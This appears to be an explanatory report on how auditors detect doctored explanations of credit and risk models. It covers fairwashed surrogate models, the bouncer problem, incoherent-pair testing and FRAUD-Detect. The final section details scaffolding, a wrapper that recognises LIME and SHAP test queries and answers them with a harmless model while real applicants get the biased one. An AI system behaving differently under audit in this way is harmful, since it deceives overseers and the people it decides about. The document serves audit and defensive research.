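# How much an auditor must know about a model to detect a doctored explanation

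## What a doctored explanation is, and what an auditor may see

Organisations approve credit, triage patients and moderate speech using models, which are programs that learn from past records how to score a case. When someone asks the reason for a decision, the organisation can supply an explanation or let an outsider run explanation software on the model. An explanation is doctored if somebody has deliberately made it misstate what the model's decisions depend on. How easily an outsider can detect this depends on how much of the model and the material around it they can see.

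A bank's model refuses someone a loan, and US law requires the bank to send the applicant an adverse action notice, a letter that states the "principal reasons" for the refusal. This letter gives missed payments and too many recent credit inquiries as the reasons. The bank is the operator, the organisation that runs the model and undergoes the audit. The auditor is an outside party who checks how the model reaches its decisions.

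The two reasons come from a set of numbers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) works through a case of this kind, using a method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for such letters. The model scores the risk of default in log-odds, a rescaled probability. Compared with an approved reference applicant, missed payments raise this applicant's score by 3 and inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4, but either one alone adds nothing. The method splits that 4 evenly, so the four features get 3, 2.5, 2 and 2. A list like this, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output, is called an attribution. The letter has room for two reasons, so it names the two with the highest numbers, missed payments and inquiries.

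The letter is misleading even though the bank has been honest. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the letter. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

If the model had relied on the applicant's ethnicity and the bank had sent the same letter, the letter would be doctored. It would also be unlawful, because under the official interpretation of the US credit rules, reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but as Shanklin and colleagues point out, the duty to give accurate reasons still applies. The rules don't prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons, so two honest banks can explain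 the same refusal differently.

### How the tools produce an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes thousands of copies of the application with some entries changed and gets the model's score for each one. It gives a copy at distance *D* from the original a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), so closer copies count more, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Then it fits a simple linear formula to the weighted scores, usually with only a few features, and the coefficients are the attribution. For text and images, LIME instead masks or replaces words or image patches, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes.

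LIME needs little more than the ability to query the model, and it can use yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. Its weakness is that it approximates the model with a linear formula. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear formula. The fit can be poor in practice. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran LIME on a model that predicts income from US census records, and the median fit accounted for only about 55% of the weighted variation in the scores.

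SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average output and asks how each feature moves it towards the output for the case in hand. The even split of the 4 points in the loan case comes from a close relative of SHAP, and it shows the procedure. Begin with the reference applicant and switch the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. If credit history switches before credit use, it adds nothing, and credit use adds 4 when its turn comes. In the opposite order credit history gets the 4. Averaged over all orders, each gets 2. In general the attribution of feature *i* is

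$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is the set already switched, and *f*(*S*) is the model's average output with only those features at the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the average output.

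SHAP fills in the features not yet switched with values from background data, the reference records against which it compares the case. So SHAP needs background data as well as the ability to query the model. For a linear model that treats features independently, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average, so the choice of records directly affects the attribution. The number of possible feature sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice the software uses only a sample of them. Patel used 1,500 combinations with 40 background records each, which took about 60,000 model evaluations to explain one decision.

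Gradient attributions use the gradient, the rate at which a model's output changes as each input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed it for image classifiers with a single backward pass through the network, which requires the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or an interface that returns gradients. Plain gradients can miss an important input when the output has stopped changing with it. If a risk score stops rising once debt passes some level, an applicant far above that level gets a gradient of zero for debt, even if debt was the reason for the rejection. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) fixes this with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one.

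A surrogate model is a simple, readable model offered as an approximation of a complex one. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) query the complex model on many inputs and train a decision tree on the answers. The tree is informative only if it approximates the original well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes two standards for this: agreement on a finite set of tested points and agreement on every possible input. Checking agreement on every input is NP-hard even when comparing a single tree with a collection of trees, so no known algorithm stays fast on all large cases.

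That gap makes abuse possible. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) produced short rule lists that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but looked considerably fairer than the model. Fairwashing is now the general name for making an unfair model look fair by manipulating explanations or audit answers.

### Telling a weak explanation from a false one

A mismatch between an explanation and the model does not prove that the explanation was doctored, because explanation methods often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

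Some of this disagreement would remain even if the software had no errors. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 and 0 and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit for the output to the first input. SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, assigns half to each. Both answers follow from reasonable rules, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

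Tests of an explanation's faithfulness can conflict too. One common test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks that the score stays about the same. Another deletes those features and checks that the score falls. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. An explanation that names only one factor passes the first test but fails the second, because the other factor still triggers the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so an auditor has to justify the choice of test before accusing anyone based on its result.

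Discrepancies can also arise by chance, because LIME and SHAP both draw random samples, and a second run on an unchanged model gives slightly different numbers. Patel measured this variation and used it as a noise floor. Any auditor who can query the model can do the same by running the tool several times with different random seeds on the same model and cases, recording how far each attribution moves, and calling a discrepancy large only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of those movements. LIME was about five times noisier than SHAP at the settings Patel used.

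The noise floor guards against only one kind of unfair accusation. When Patel sorted ages into three equal-width bands before passing them to the same model, SHAP's score for age typically moved by 59 times the noise floor, though fewer than 6% of the predicted classes changed. Such banding is routine in data preparation, so a bank could do it innocently and still alarm an auditor who compares scores. Rankings are a steadier guide here, since the top three features typically stayed the same. They vary more between models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which used Taiwanese credit card data, found that features of middling importance often change rank from one model to another, and those can be the candidates for the last reason listed in a refusal letter.

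An auditor can mistakenly accuse an honest operator (a false accusation) or clear a dishonest one (missed tampering). Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more tampering but also produces more false accusations.

AUROC summarises how well the scores separate manipulated cases from honest ones across all the cutoffs an auditor could pick. It is the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated case scores above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three manipulated cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the manipulated case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.

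A detector with a high AUROC can still be wrong about most of the operators it flags. If ten of 1,000 operators doctor their explanations, a detector that catches nine of the ten and flags 5% of the honest operators will accuse nine guilty operators and about 50 honest ones. More than four in five of the accused would be honest.

### The levels of access

An auditor may see a model's activations and log-probabilities. An activation is the value a unit inside the network takes while the network processes an input. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a possible output, such as the next word of a text.

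| Access | What the auditor gets | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Submits test applications and reads "approved" or "refused" |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internals, such as raw scores, log-probabilities or some activations | Also reads the default risk behind each answer |
| White-box | Can inspect and run the full model, including weights, activations and gradients | Traces an application through the model's own calculations |
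| Records | Sees material around the model, such as training data, code, logs and documentation | Reads the code that prepares applications and the log of past refusals |

Records access is a separate dimension from the other three. An auditor may have the full model but no training data, or extensive documentation but no way to query the model.

Authors draw these lines differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same scheme and calls the last category "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also puts log-probabilities and activations in grey-box, but treats information about the model and the time auditors have to work separately.

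*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) is about investigations after something has gone wrong. It uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a language model), without the weights. Its white-box access includes the training data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access covers the weights, training procedure and source code, but typically not the training data. If an audit report specifies only "white-box" access, readers therefore can't tell whether anyone looked at the training data. From here on, this report uses the terms as defined in the table, so logs and system prompts count as records. How much access auditors should get is a separate dispute.

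### Where an explanation can change on its way to the auditor

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) is the standard survey of attacks on explanations, covering more than 50 papers. It sorts the common attacks into ten types, most of which work by changing the data, the model or both. Usually the attack changes the explanation but leaves the predictions nearly the same, so checking the model's accuracy does not reveal it. One type instead changes the prediction and keeps the explanation as it was, which hides the change in prediction.

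An explanation of the loan refusal passes through these points, and somebody can alter it at each:

1. The training data. Altered records produce a model with different attributions.
2. The weights. An operator can retrain a finished model so that its attributions change and its decisions hardly do.
3. The choice of model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) separates editing a model's parameters from searching through many models and presenting a convenient one, where nobody edits anything.
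4. Data preparation. The banding of ages that an honest bank might use is also open to a dishonest one.
5. The case itself. Small changes to an input can redirect its attribution. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) did this to detectors of fake audio, keeping both the classifications and the measured sound quality.
6. The response to testing. LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial applications, and a wrapper can route those to a harmless model while real applicants go to the biased one. This is scaffolding.
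7. The background data. Whoever picks the reference records influences what SHAP reports.
8. The stated reason. The operator can write a false one, or offer a flattering surrogate. Even an accurate text can change in transit: *When AI Persuades* (2026) considers software between a language model and its reader that intercepts and rewrites the explanation.
9. The handover. The production model, the one that makes the real decisions, may differ from the one the operator showed to the auditor.

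Reading an explanation carefully is a poor safeguard against manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes an experiment in which 140 crowdworkers used manipulated explanations to judge whether a model had classified film reviews correctly, and many were deceived. The survey also lists attacks that no published defence clearly addressed at the time, including poisoned data and backdoors, which are hidden patterns that change a model's behaviour when they appear in an input. Baniecki and Biecek also warn of "XAI-washing" (XAI is short for explainable AI), in which a company points to its explanation tools to satisfy a legal requirement although the explanations are not authentic.

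## Explanations written by the operator

The applicant in the loan case receives one decision and one letter. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that someone in that position cannot tell a true reason from an invented one. The title refers to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. Since that is illegal, he gives them some other reason that they are likely to accept.

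### Why one answer is never enough

Le Merrer and Trédan split the features of a case into permitted ones, *a*, and forbidden ones, *z*. Forbidden features are any the operator does not want to admit using, which can include a trade secret as well as ethnicity. The model's decision is *C*(*a*, *z*). A model is innocent if changing *z* never changes the decision, whatever *a* is.

The operator must meet a fairly strict standard. Every decision comes with an explanation that concerns the applicant's own features and fits the decision she received, all of which she can check. The explanation should also work as a rule, so that anyone with the stated features would get the same decision, but she can't check this because she sees only her own case.

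A dishonest operator makes the decision with the discriminatory model, then explains an innocent model that gives the same decision on this one application. Such a model always exists. The crudest version refuses this applicant's exact combination of permitted features and approves every other. More plausible ones are also common, because exactly half of all possible innocent models agree with any given decision. For each one that refuses the application, another reverses all its decisions and so approves it. Whatever letter the dishonest bank sends, an honest bank could have sent the same letter with the same decision, so an applicant who has only the letter cannot tell the two banks apart.

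In the later journal version, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) describe a club that turns away disguised visitors aged 60 or over and admits younger ones. A disguised 62-year-old is told that the club does not let in disguised people. A disguised 49-year-old gets in and is told that the club allows disguised people. Each explanation is consistent with the decision that visitor received, so the two can find the contradiction only by comparing what they were told. Loan applicants have even less chance of noticing a contradiction, because the bank sends its reasons only to people it refuses.

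### Incoherent pairs

The two visitors have the same permitted features but receive different decisions, so *C*(*a*, *z*) ≠ *C*(*a*, *z*′). Le Merrer and Trédan call such cases an incoherent pair.

An innocent model cannot produce such a pair, since its decision never changes with *z*. An auditor who finds one has therefore proved that the model uses a forbidden feature. The pair also refutes the stated reason, because if these permitted features were enough for a refusal, the twin with the same features would have got a refusal too. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one incoherent pair, since the decisions of a model with none would depend on *a* alone.

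The test uses the model's decisions and not its explanations, so black-box access is enough. The auditor changes only the forbidden entries in an application, submits both versions and compares the decisions.

The proof assumes a fixed model. An innocent operator can give two different answers if it updates the model between the two submissions or if the model is partly random, so the auditor should submit both versions again before accusing anyone. She also has to know every feature the model uses, because two applications that match on the form may differ in something the bank looked up itself. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that users of online platforms often don't know all the features, and cite a count of up to 893 for advertising on Facebook alone.

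A refusal letter is also a looser explanation than the one in the proof, because it gives the "principal reasons" rather than a complete rule. An incoherent pair shows that ethnicity changed the decision, but missed payments may still have influenced it.

Proxies are a bigger weakness in the test. If ethnicity isn't an input to the model but the model uses postcode, which closely tracks ethnicity, swapping the ethnicity on the form won't change the output. The test detects this only if the auditor thought to put postcode on the forbidden list.

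### How many pairs it takes

An incoherent pair always exists, but in the worst case an auditor would have to search every possible input to find it. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how long the search takes on a more realistic model. They used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank clients with 24 features each, and trained 30 small neural networks to label clients as good or bad risks. They treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then took 50 clients that the networks had not trained on and replaced each client's forbidden values with those of each of the other 49, first one feature at a time and then all four together. They counted how often the decision flipped.

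If a fraction *p* of pairs is incoherent, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 1% gives the number of pairs for 99% confidence:

$$n=\frac{\ln(0.01)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Feature changed | Decisions that flipped | Pairs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
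| All four at once | 4.25% | 107 |

At 99% confidence, the formula gives 106.04 for all four features, which rounds up to 107. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 for the same confidence level, but 160 is the correct figure for 99.9%, which uses ln(0.001) instead of ln(0.01). Their other four figures are also correct for 99.9%, except that those for employment and age are swapped.

Changing all the features at once is the fastest way to detect a problem, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. To find that feature, the auditor has to go back to changing one at a time, which takes longer.

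A clean result is limited evidence because the auditor does not know *p* beforehand. A model with 4.25% or more incoherent pairs would almost certainly produce at least one in a test of 107 pairs, but a model with only 0.27% would produce none three times in four. Across the 30 networks, the rate averaged 4.25%, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. A network one standard deviation below the average would need 409 pairs for the same chance of detection.

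Le Merrer and Trédan also tried replacing one forbidden feature at a time with a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100. This flipped 8.09% of decisions, which reduces the number of pairs needed to 55. However, the applications look artificial, and an operator may recognise them as tests.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that detection is arguably impractical for an isolated user, and that seems right. Nobody can apply for the same loan a hundred times at different ages, and an operator can limit how many queries it accepts. Users could pool their cases, but they would have to share private details such as their savings. An auditor with an automated connection could easily test 107 pairs, and even 1,704 is a small job compared with the roughly 60,000 model evaluations that Patel's SHAP runs needed to explain one decision. The auditor here needs the right to keep submitting queries and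 some assurance that the answers come from the production model.

Serious discrimination is also easier to find than slight discrimination. Let *b* be the approval rate of the favoured group, and let α be the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by *b*. Assume that anyone approved as a member of the disadvantaged group would also be approved as a member of the favoured group. A pair is incoherent exactly when the favoured twin gets the loan and the other does not, which happens with probability *b*(1 − α). US employment regulators treat an α below 0.8 as a warning sign. If α = 0.8 and *b* = 50%, one pair in ten is incoherent and 44 pairs are enough. If *b* is 20%, the auditor needs 113 pairs.

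### What honest explanations would save

These counts assume that the auditor picks pairs at random, and Le Merrer and Trédan grant that better search strategies may exist. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, found some for nearly the same question, whether changing one particular feature alone can change the decision. They assume that the auditor knows what type of model the operator runs and receives a truthful explanation with every answer.

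Explanations save the most queries when the model is linear, meaning that it adds up the features with fixed weights and approves anyone above a cutoff. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest application that would have got the opposite decision. The shortest route across the cutoff changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the closest approved version of an applicant has 3 more units of income and 1 more unit of age, then age has a third of the weight of income. If the age is the same in both versions, the model ignores age. One query is therefore enough to show whether the model uses age. Without explanations, the auditor would have to learn the weights from yes-or-no answers, and the number of queries would grow with the number of features.

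For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path the case took through the tree. If the suspect feature isn't on the path, the auditor changes one value so that the case takes a different branch, reads the new path, and carries on. In the worst case this means walking through the whole tree. On average it was much quicker, as Yadav and colleagues found when they ran the search 1,000 times on each of several trees:

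| Dataset and depth of tree | Average queries with true paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census incomes), depth 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, depth 12 | 9 | 299 |
| Credit card default, depth 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card default, depth 15 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover type, depth 15 | 2 | 9 |

A decision tree can split on a feature and still reach the same decision down both branches. An auditor who sees age on a path should therefore confirm that age can change the outcome, by finding two inputs that differ only in age and receive different decisions.

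Other explanations help less reliably. An anchor gives a range for each feature within which the decision stays the same. Truthful anchors can be so narrow that they add no information beyond the decision. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries on the Adult data.

None of this works if the explanations may be false. Yadav and colleagues consider an operator who gives correct decisions, perhaps because the auditor already holds some real ones to compare, but lies about the reasons. The auditor then has to verify each explanation before using it. A counterfactual is correct if the other application gets the opposite decision and no closer application does. The auditor can check the first condition with one query. The second is the important one, because a false counterfactual can lead to a genuine approval while leaving out the forbidden feature. To test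 it, the auditor samples applications closer to the original and looks for one with the opposite decision. Finding one proves the explanation false, but she learns little if she finds none, because for some types of model it is computationally hard to prove that no closer one exists.

Anchors are hard to verify for a different reason, which is the number of samples required. An anchor comes with a stated precision, the share of cases inside its ranges that really get the same decision, and the auditor can estimate it by sampling. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many samples. By the bound that Yadav and colleagues use, checking the precision of a single anchor to within one percentage point, with 99% confidence, takes about 26,500 samples. With the same confidence, random testing would find a feature that flips 1% of pairs in 459 pairs. When the operator is likely to lie, they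 advise the auditor to ignore the anchors and test at random. The reductions in the table apply only if the auditor already has grounds to trust the operator or can get proof that the explanation really came from the model.

### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

An operator may instead offer a surrogate, which covers all its decisions at once. Le Merrer and Trédan regard any mismatch between the explained model and the real decisions as proof of manipulation. That is fair when the operator presents a reason as a rule, but an operator offering a surrogate claims only to approximate the decisions. Some errors are therefore expected, and a dishonest operator can choose which cases the surrogate gets wrong.

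A fairwashed surrogate agrees with the real model in most cases (high fidelity) but is much less unfair. Aïvodji and colleagues measured unfairness as the parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

Their program, LaundryML, searches many short rule lists for ones that agree closely with the model but have a smaller gap between groups. On the Adult data, the real model had a parity gap of 0.13 between men and women, while the chosen surrogate had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records from Florida with predictions of reoffending, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, with 74.8% agreement. Aïvodji and colleagues then ran an attribution tool on the real models and the surrogates. Gender was the second most important feature in the real Adult model and the least important in its surrogate.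 The tool was correct about the surrogate, which does make little use of gender.

LaundryML can also automate the bouncer's excuse by producing an explanation for each person who contests a decision. Aïvodji and colleagues tested it on 2,634 women whom the Adult model had rejected and whose cases lay in a region where the model treated the sexes differently. At the strongest fairness setting, LaundryML found a rule list for every woman that had no parity gap and still rejected her.

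A surrogate tailored to one set of complainants can also match the operator's model on other people, and can still match after the operator updates the model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of both on four datasets. Surrogates with at most half the real model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card defaults. Their fidelity was almost as high on people they had not been fitted to. One surrogate that matched a neural network on 95% of cases also matched three other types of model on 93% to 95%. High fidelity is therefore no evidence that a surrogate is honest, and a fidelity check on new people will miss most of the dishonest ones.

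The same study offers a way to measure an operator's opportunity to fairwash. The auditor looks for the surrogate with the smallest parity gap among all those of a given type that match the real decisions about equally well. If even that gap is close to the real model's, the operator had little opportunity. Simple linear surrogates had a wider range of gaps for Adult than for COMPAS, so an operator would find it easier to hide unfairness on Adult. Ample opportunity does not prove fairwashing, because an honest operator may have had it too.

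### Why an honest surrogate also looks too fair

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proves that an auditor who accuses the operator whenever the surrogate's parity gap is smaller than the real model's would also accuse honest operators.

Suppose, for example, that a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. In both groups, an honest surrogate keeps 90% of the model's approvals and turns 10% of its refusals into approvals. Among the men it loses 6 approvals and gains 4, so it approves 58. Among the women it loses 4 and gains 6, so it approves 42. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 although nobody has cheated. Random mistakes narrow the gap because the favoured group has more approvals to lose and the other group has more refusals to overturn.

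In general, if the surrogate keeps a share *T* of approvals and overturns a share *F* of refusals, and both shares are the same in each group, then

$$\text{surrogate's gap}=\text{model's gap}\times(T-F)$$

*T* − *F* equals 1 only for a surrogate that copies the model perfectly. Any less accurate surrogate of an unfair model therefore understates the model's unfairness, and the only complete fix is to make the model itself fair.

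The COMPAS surrogate that LaundryML found agreed with its model on 74.8% of cases. If its mistakes had fallen evenly over both groups and both outcomes, *T* would be 0.748 and *F* would be 0.252, and the formula would reduce the model's gap of 0.17 by about half, to 0.084. The surrogate's actual gap was 0.080, so an auditor who saw only the fidelity and the two gaps could not tell it from an honest but inaccurate surrogate.

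The theorem covers only surrogates whose gap is no larger than the model's, on the grounds that no operator would choose to look worse than it is. But an honest surrogate whose mistakes happen to fall unevenly can either overstate or understate the gap.

### Comparing the mistakes in each group

If the size of the gap does not give a fairwashed surrogate away, the placing of its mistakes might. Suppose the same bank offers a second surrogate, also with 90% fidelity, that approves 52 men and 48 women:

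| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Real model's approvals that the surrogate keeps | 51 of 60 (85%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Real model's refusals that the surrogate overturns | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

The gap is now 4 points. Almost all the mistakes about men are lost approvals, and almost all the mistakes about women are overturned refusals. By the formula above, ordinary inaccuracy at these rates accounts for only 3.5 of the missing 16 points, and the other 12.5 come from treating the two groups differently.

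FRAUD-Detect, the test that Shamsabadi and colleagues built on their theorem, turns this pattern into a number:

1. Collect the real decisions that a set of people received, and record which group each person belongs to.
2. Run the surrogate on the same people.
3. For each group, compute the confusion matrix, which here consists of four rates: approvals kept, refusals overturned, refusals kept and approvals lost.
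4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two groups' rates, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.
5. Flag the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

With *mₖ* for the men's four rates and *wₖ* for the women's, the divergence is

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{4}m_k\ln\frac{m_k}{w_k}$$

For the honest surrogate, every ratio is 1, so *D* is 0. For the second surrogate, the men's rates are 0.85, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.15, and the women's are 0.975, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.025. The four terms are −0.117, −0.045, 0.134 and 0.269, and *D* is 0.24. In real data with only 100 people in each group, chance alone would give an honest surrogate a *D* of about 0.04 on average.

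This requires little access. The auditor needs to run the surrogate, which the operator has already handed over, but she doesn't need to query the real model. The decisions come from the people who complained, and the bank issued them before anyone asked for an audit, so it can't tailor them to the audit. The test currently handles yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and the parity gap as the measure of fairness.

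Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, Adult and the Portuguese bank marketing data, with four types of real model and two types of surrogate. The divergence rose as the fairwashing got heavier. For decision trees that explained one of the COMPAS models, halving the surrogate's parity gap roughly quadrupled the divergence. The largest differences they report between honest and fairwashed surrogates are over 0.6, but most were much smaller. On the bank marketing data, the divergence showed almost no sign of fairwashing. For one combination of model and surrogate, it averaged 0.035 with mild fairwashing and 0.034 with heavy fairwashing.

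They also considered an operator who knows about the test and looks for the fairest surrogate that would still pass it. Their main result is that such an operator could only reach parity gaps above 10%. There is good reason to expect some limit like this, because if the surrogate's mistakes have to look alike in both groups, the theorem's formula applies and the operator can shrink the gap only by making the surrogate less accurate. Halving the gap would take a surrogate that is wrong in one case out of four, which a fidelity check would detect.

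The 10% figure depends on the threshold. One COMPAS model had a real gap of 0.214. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest accurate surrogate that passed had a gap of 0.107, so the operator could hide half of the unfairness. At a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap passed. The 10% figure also cannot be a general floor, because the real models for the bank marketing data had gaps of only 7% to 10%.

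A strict threshold brings back the problem of false accusations. On COMPAS, surrogates with only mild fairwashing had average divergences between 0.10 and 0.17, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag many surrogates that hardly differ from honest ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise says in its review of these methods that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that some difference is inevitable with any imperfect surrogate.

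No single threshold suits every case, since 0.1 is too strict for COMPAS and would never raise an alarm on the bank marketing data. An auditor can instead set one for each case, as with the noise floor for LIME and SHAP. She trains honest surrogates of the same type as the operator's on many random samples of the people, using the same real decisions, and records each surrogate's divergence. If the divergence of the operator's surrogate is above the 95th percentile of those values, ordinary inaccuracy is unlikely to be the cause, and she has grounds to ask how the operator chose that surrogate.

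## Models that behave differently when an explanation tool tests them

An auditor who distrusts the operator's explanations can run LIME or SHAP on the model herself. Both tools query the model on altered copies of a real case, and many of these copies describe people who are very unlikely to exist. If the operator's software recognises these queries, it can answer them differently from real applications.

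### Why test inputs are easy to recognise

For tabular data, LIME makes its copies by adding random noise to each feature separately, while SHAP mixes the applicant's values with values from the background data. Both procedures ignore correlations between features, so the copies may include a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) plots real COMPAS records alongside LIME's copies, with all the features compressed into two dimensions. Even with that loss of detail, the copies are distributed very differently from the real records.

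Scaffolding exploits this difference with a wrapper that first judges whether an input looks real:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a test}\end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the biased model and *ψ* is a harmless one. Real applicants still get biased decisions, but the explanation tool mostly measures *ψ*. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) compare scaffolding to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the cars' software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

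In the COMPAS experiment, Slack and colleagues used a biased model that rated every African-American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. The harmless model used only a random feature they had added to the data. With the wrapper in place, LIME ranked the random feature first for every defendant in the test set. The wrapper was less effective against SHAP, but SHAP still no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants.

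Fooling SHAP also kept the operator from using the biased model on every real case. SHAP's copies contain many real values, so the wrapper sometimes misclassified real defendants as tests and gave them the harmless model's answer. The wrapped model gave the same answer as the biased one on 91% of real COMPAS cases, but only 75% in Communities and Crime, a dataset about 1,994 US communities. The wrapper for LIME reproduced all of the biased model's decisions.

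The deception worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood or summarised SHAP's background data with 5 or 15 typical records instead of 10. Changing tools was more useful than changing settings, because a wrapper designed for LIME had no effect on SHAP, although wrappers designed for SHAP worked on LIME to varying degrees.

### Comparing each answer with its neighbours

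A wrapped model gives artificial applicants different answers from those it gives to similar real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built a defence on this inconsistency. Its core is KNN-CAD, which scores how normal an answer is, given the answers to the most similar real cases:

1. The auditor collects real records, submits them to the model and stores the answers.
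2. For any new input, she finds the *k* most similar stored records. Carmichael and Scheirer used 15.
3. She divides these neighbours into those with the same answer as the new input and those with the opposite answer.
4. She summarises how far away each group is, for example by its most distant member. An empty group counts as infinitely far away.
5. She computes the score

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{opposite}}}{d_{\text{opposite}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

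Suppose the model refuses an artificial applicant whose approved neighbours lie within a distance of 1 and whose refused neighbours lie up to 3 away. The score is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, which is suspiciously low. If the model had approved the applicant, the score would have been 0.75. If all the neighbours have the same answer as the applicant, the score is 1.

One low score means little, because honest models also have borderline cases. CAD-Detect therefore compares whole sets of scores:

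1. Split the real records, fit KNN-CAD on one part and hold back the rest. Carmichael and Scheirer held back 10%.
2. Submit the held-back records and score the answers.
3. Let LIME or SHAP make altered copies of the same records, submit those and score the answers.
4. For each set, plot the share of inputs that score at or below each level, and measure the area under the curve. Low scores make the area larger.
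5. Subtract the area for real records from the area for copies, and flag the model if the difference reaches a chosen threshold.

Since scores run from 0 to 1, this difference is the average score of the real records minus the average score of the copies. Carmichael and Scheirer measured it on COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, with and without a wrapper. Where the table gives two figures, one is for a harmless model that used one irrelevant feature and the other is for a harmless model that used two.

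| Dataset | LIME, no wrapper | LIME, wrapper | SHAP, no wrapper | SHAP, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (7 features) | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit (25 features) | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime (100 features) | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 caught every wrapped model without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. LIME's copies are so unrealistic that even an unwrapped model's answers to them look odd, which raises the difference for that model too.

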